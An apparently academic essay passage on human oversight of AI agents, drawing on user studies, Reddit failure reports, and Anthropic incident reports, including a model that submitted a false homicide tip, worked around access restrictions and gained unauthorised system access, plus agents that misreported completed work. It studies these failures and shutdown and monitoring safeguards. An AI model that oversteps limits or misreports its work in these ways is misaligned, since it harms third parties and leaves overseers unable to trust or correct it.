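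Participants with only one available action made better decisions than those with two, four or six. They also felt less responsible for a crash, saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt that they knew less. How responsible participants felt and how accurately they chose did not differ significantly among the other three groups.

In the tenth flight, nobody could have saved the drone, whatever options they had. Participants with a choice still felt more responsible, so the feeling seems to have depended on having a choice rather than on any control over the crash. They answered after all ten flights, though, so earlier crashes may have affected their answers. How much participants felt they knew is also a poor guide to what they knew. Those with one option had seen the same kind of videos and readings as the rest, and the system had in effect told them the right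 answer. These findings are about how to design an overseer's job. They add to the reasons for not inferring control from responsibility, but they don't show which participants were in control.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as people still have a meaningful choice. But decisions improved only when people had no meaningful choice left. The experiment therefore gives little reason to keep a person in that job if the only aim is to reduce crashes.

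In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) asked about control directly. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, who each read three descriptions of how government handles taxes, welfare benefits and bail. In some descriptions, officials did the work. In others, an AI system did it and brought practical benefits, and some of these also mentioned a problem. People then rated how far they agreed with statements such as that the country was losing control over important government decisions.

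| Description | Average felt loss of control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 4.50 |
| AI, and government comes to depend on it | 5.43 |
| AI, and its decisions are hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| AI, and its decisions are hard to understand | 5.43 |

The second description raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on the same scale, even though it made people feel less in control. This fits Castelfranchi and Falcone's distinction between trust and control.

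The three problems correspond roughly to being unable to reverse the delegation, being unable to intervene in a decision, and not knowing what is going on. They had nearly the same effect. This is some evidence that knowledge matters about as much as the power to change things in what people ordinarily mean by control. The evidence would be stronger if Wuttke and colleagues had included an unrelated drawback, such as high cost, because any bad news about the system might have made people feel less in control. Respondents also had the same influence over the government whichever description they read, so the study measures a feeling of control, which can change while a person's actual control stays the same.

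### Failures that users expect to miss

*Babysitting AI Agents* examines more closely what happens when users leave agents to work. It draws on 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model identified 4,367 posts in which someone described an agent handling a delegated task badly. These posts described 6,623 failures, which the study sorts into 23 types. The most common types and one rarer type follow.

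| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Ran on without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Misreported what it had done | 10.3% |
| Used more resources than expected | 9.1% |
| Did things outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |

The second and third rows make up almost a quarter of the failures. In these cases, the user had usually given an instruction or had reason to expect a certain plan, and the agent didn't follow it. Such an instruction is the kind of earlier influence that premise 2 relies on. This influence may be getting more reliable, since the share of reports about agents failing to follow instructions or plans fell from 31 to 21 per cent over the period, though the fall could partly be due to a rise in complaints about wasted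 time and money.

The fourth row supports Baum and colleagues' worry about relying on an agent's own reports. One user learned only later that the agent had never updated one of fifteen files, though it had reported doing so. This was a little worse than no report, since a false report can stop someone from checking.

These figures are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. They also leave out every failure that no user noticed. For this reason, 73 experienced users in the same study each rated five types of failure on how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. The types they rated most serious were generally the ones they expected to be hardest to notice (the rank correlation was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites). These included bypassing a security control and taking a consequential step without asking. Participants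 judged written scenarios, so we still don't know how often users catch these failures in practice.

Before they saw any scenarios, the participants tried to recall a failure they had experienced, and only 36 of the 73 described a specific one. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. Gentry's account of shared control relies on expectations people can form from experience. But if users overlook the worst failures and forget many of the others, their experience may give them more confidence than the agent deserves. An owner who has inspected five finished kitchens has a better basis for her expectations than a user who has only read an agent's summaries of its own work.

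Users who had experienced failures mostly responded by rewriting their instructions or checking more of the work. One stopped trusting the agent's summary and began reading the record of every change before accepting it. These users combine watching with rule-making, using what they find when they check to decide which rules to write.

### The false homicide tip

Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. On 18 July 2026 the model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam.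 *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover what had happened.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company told the police, describes unintended actions on real websites and systems, including submitting sensitive forms and working around restrictions on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic calls the practical effects minimal, and says that in most cases the model couldn't complete its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

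Anthropic was running the exercise and could presumably have ended it at any time, but like the owner with only a phone, it didn't know it had a reason to. The case shows that the power to stop a task can be useless without that knowledge. By the time anyone found out, the model had already sent the form, so stopping it would have achieved nothing. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter safeguards for irreversible actions like this, such as sending an email, than for reversible ones, such as drafting it.

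A defender of the influence view can say that the company designed its influence badly, since anyone who tells a model to perform tasks on random web pages should expect it to fill in forms. Cutting off web access is a limit set in advance, and it will prevent a repetition whether or not anyone is watching. That is true, but it works by ending tests on live websites, just as an owner can make sure that nobody tiles the wrong wall by cancelling the tiling.

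An earlier set of incidents raises a harder question about the epistemic condition, which allows a principal to be ignorant if she can find out in time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking security tests and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that came to light in August and contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

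The company had the evidence of the fourth incident in its own files for about seven months. In one sense it could have found out at any time, but it had no reason to look at that transcript rather than any of the millions of others, so it was not much better placed than if the file had not existed. This suggests that "can find out in time" requires both access to the facts and something that directs the principal's attention to the right ones, as Pettit's alarm bells do.

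Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an alarm of this kind for models that try to break out of a test or unexpectedly get internet access. When the system detects an attempt, it blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person. This is probably the only order that can work for actions that take a second or two.

### A power to stop, and when to use it

According to The Next Web, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced AI models like powerful insiders who might make mistakes or be compromised. He also argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, which makes the physical condition a rule for business. This is good advice, but following it would not have helped the police in Philadelphia.

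Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt had already examined the gap formally in *Human Control* (2023). They define a property called shutdown instructability, which has three conditions. The agent must shut down when the human tells it to. The human must be vigilant, which means that she gives the instruction when letting the agent continue would be worse for her than shutting it down. Shutting down must also be safe. Stopping work on a house with half the roof off, for example, would not meet this last condition.

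An agent's obedience is not enough if its user doesn't notice trouble. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 to her when it goes well, which happens nine times in ten, and loses her 100 when it goes badly. If she shuts the agent down in time, she gets 0. If she never notices trouble, she can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, whether or not the agent would have obeyed her. If she always notices, she can expect 9. If she notices 13.6 per cent of the time, like Anthropic's testers, she can expect 0.36. An obedient agent is therefore worth having only if the user, or someone acting for her, is in a position to give the right instruction.

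This is the best formal support for combining the two conditions as premise 6 does. But the vigilance requirement is conditional. If the agent never goes wrong, the user never needs to give the instruction and can be as inattentive as she likes. Supporters of the influence view can fairly point out that an absent principal with a good enough delegate meets the requirement without doing anything. They still have to explain how she would know her delegate is that good.

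### Checking whether the principal is still there

Most of these safeguards check on the agent. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* proposes checking on the principal too. Software normally confirms that the principal authorised the agent when she gave it the task, or when it logged in. Under the draft, systems would check, at the moment the agent acts, whether she can still "authorize, redirect, revoke, or validate" what it is doing. The draft distinguishes five states.

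- Normal: she is reachable and capable, and her current instructions apply.
- Temporarily unavailable: she is away for an expected and limited time, and her earlier instructions still hold.
- Impaired: she is present but may not be able to confirm or change her wishes properly. The agent does only what she authorised for this situation and puts any new instructions on hold.
- Unresponsive: nobody can reach her, and authority passes to a person she named beforehand.
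- Permanently incapacitated: that person, or another legal representative, takes over and follows the wishes she expressed earlier.

The owner who is silent in week three counts as temporarily unavailable, so an agent doing the builder's job would carry on. If she were still missing in week eight, the agent might class her as unresponsive and turn to her sister. Like agency law, the proposal lets a delegate act for someone who can't intervene, without implying that the person is in control at the time. It also, in effect, sets a time limit on the owner's earlier influence, which her arrangement with the builder lacks.

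In "ghost execution", a danger the draft describes, an agent's permissions remain valid after the purpose behind them has gone. For example, an agent might keep ordering tiles for a house that its principal has sold. Checking the principal's state might show that she is unreachable, in which case someone else could review the task, but it would not show that she no longer wants the tiles.

The check could even make a change of mind harder to act on. The draft suggests inferring a person's state partly from whether she is behaving as usual, and leaves open who has the authority to decide. Suppose the owner calls the agent at three in the morning from a borrowed satellite phone and tells it to forget the breakfast bar. If the agent took the strange hour, the unknown number and the contradiction of everything she had said before as signs of impairment, it would put her instruction on hold and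 keep building.
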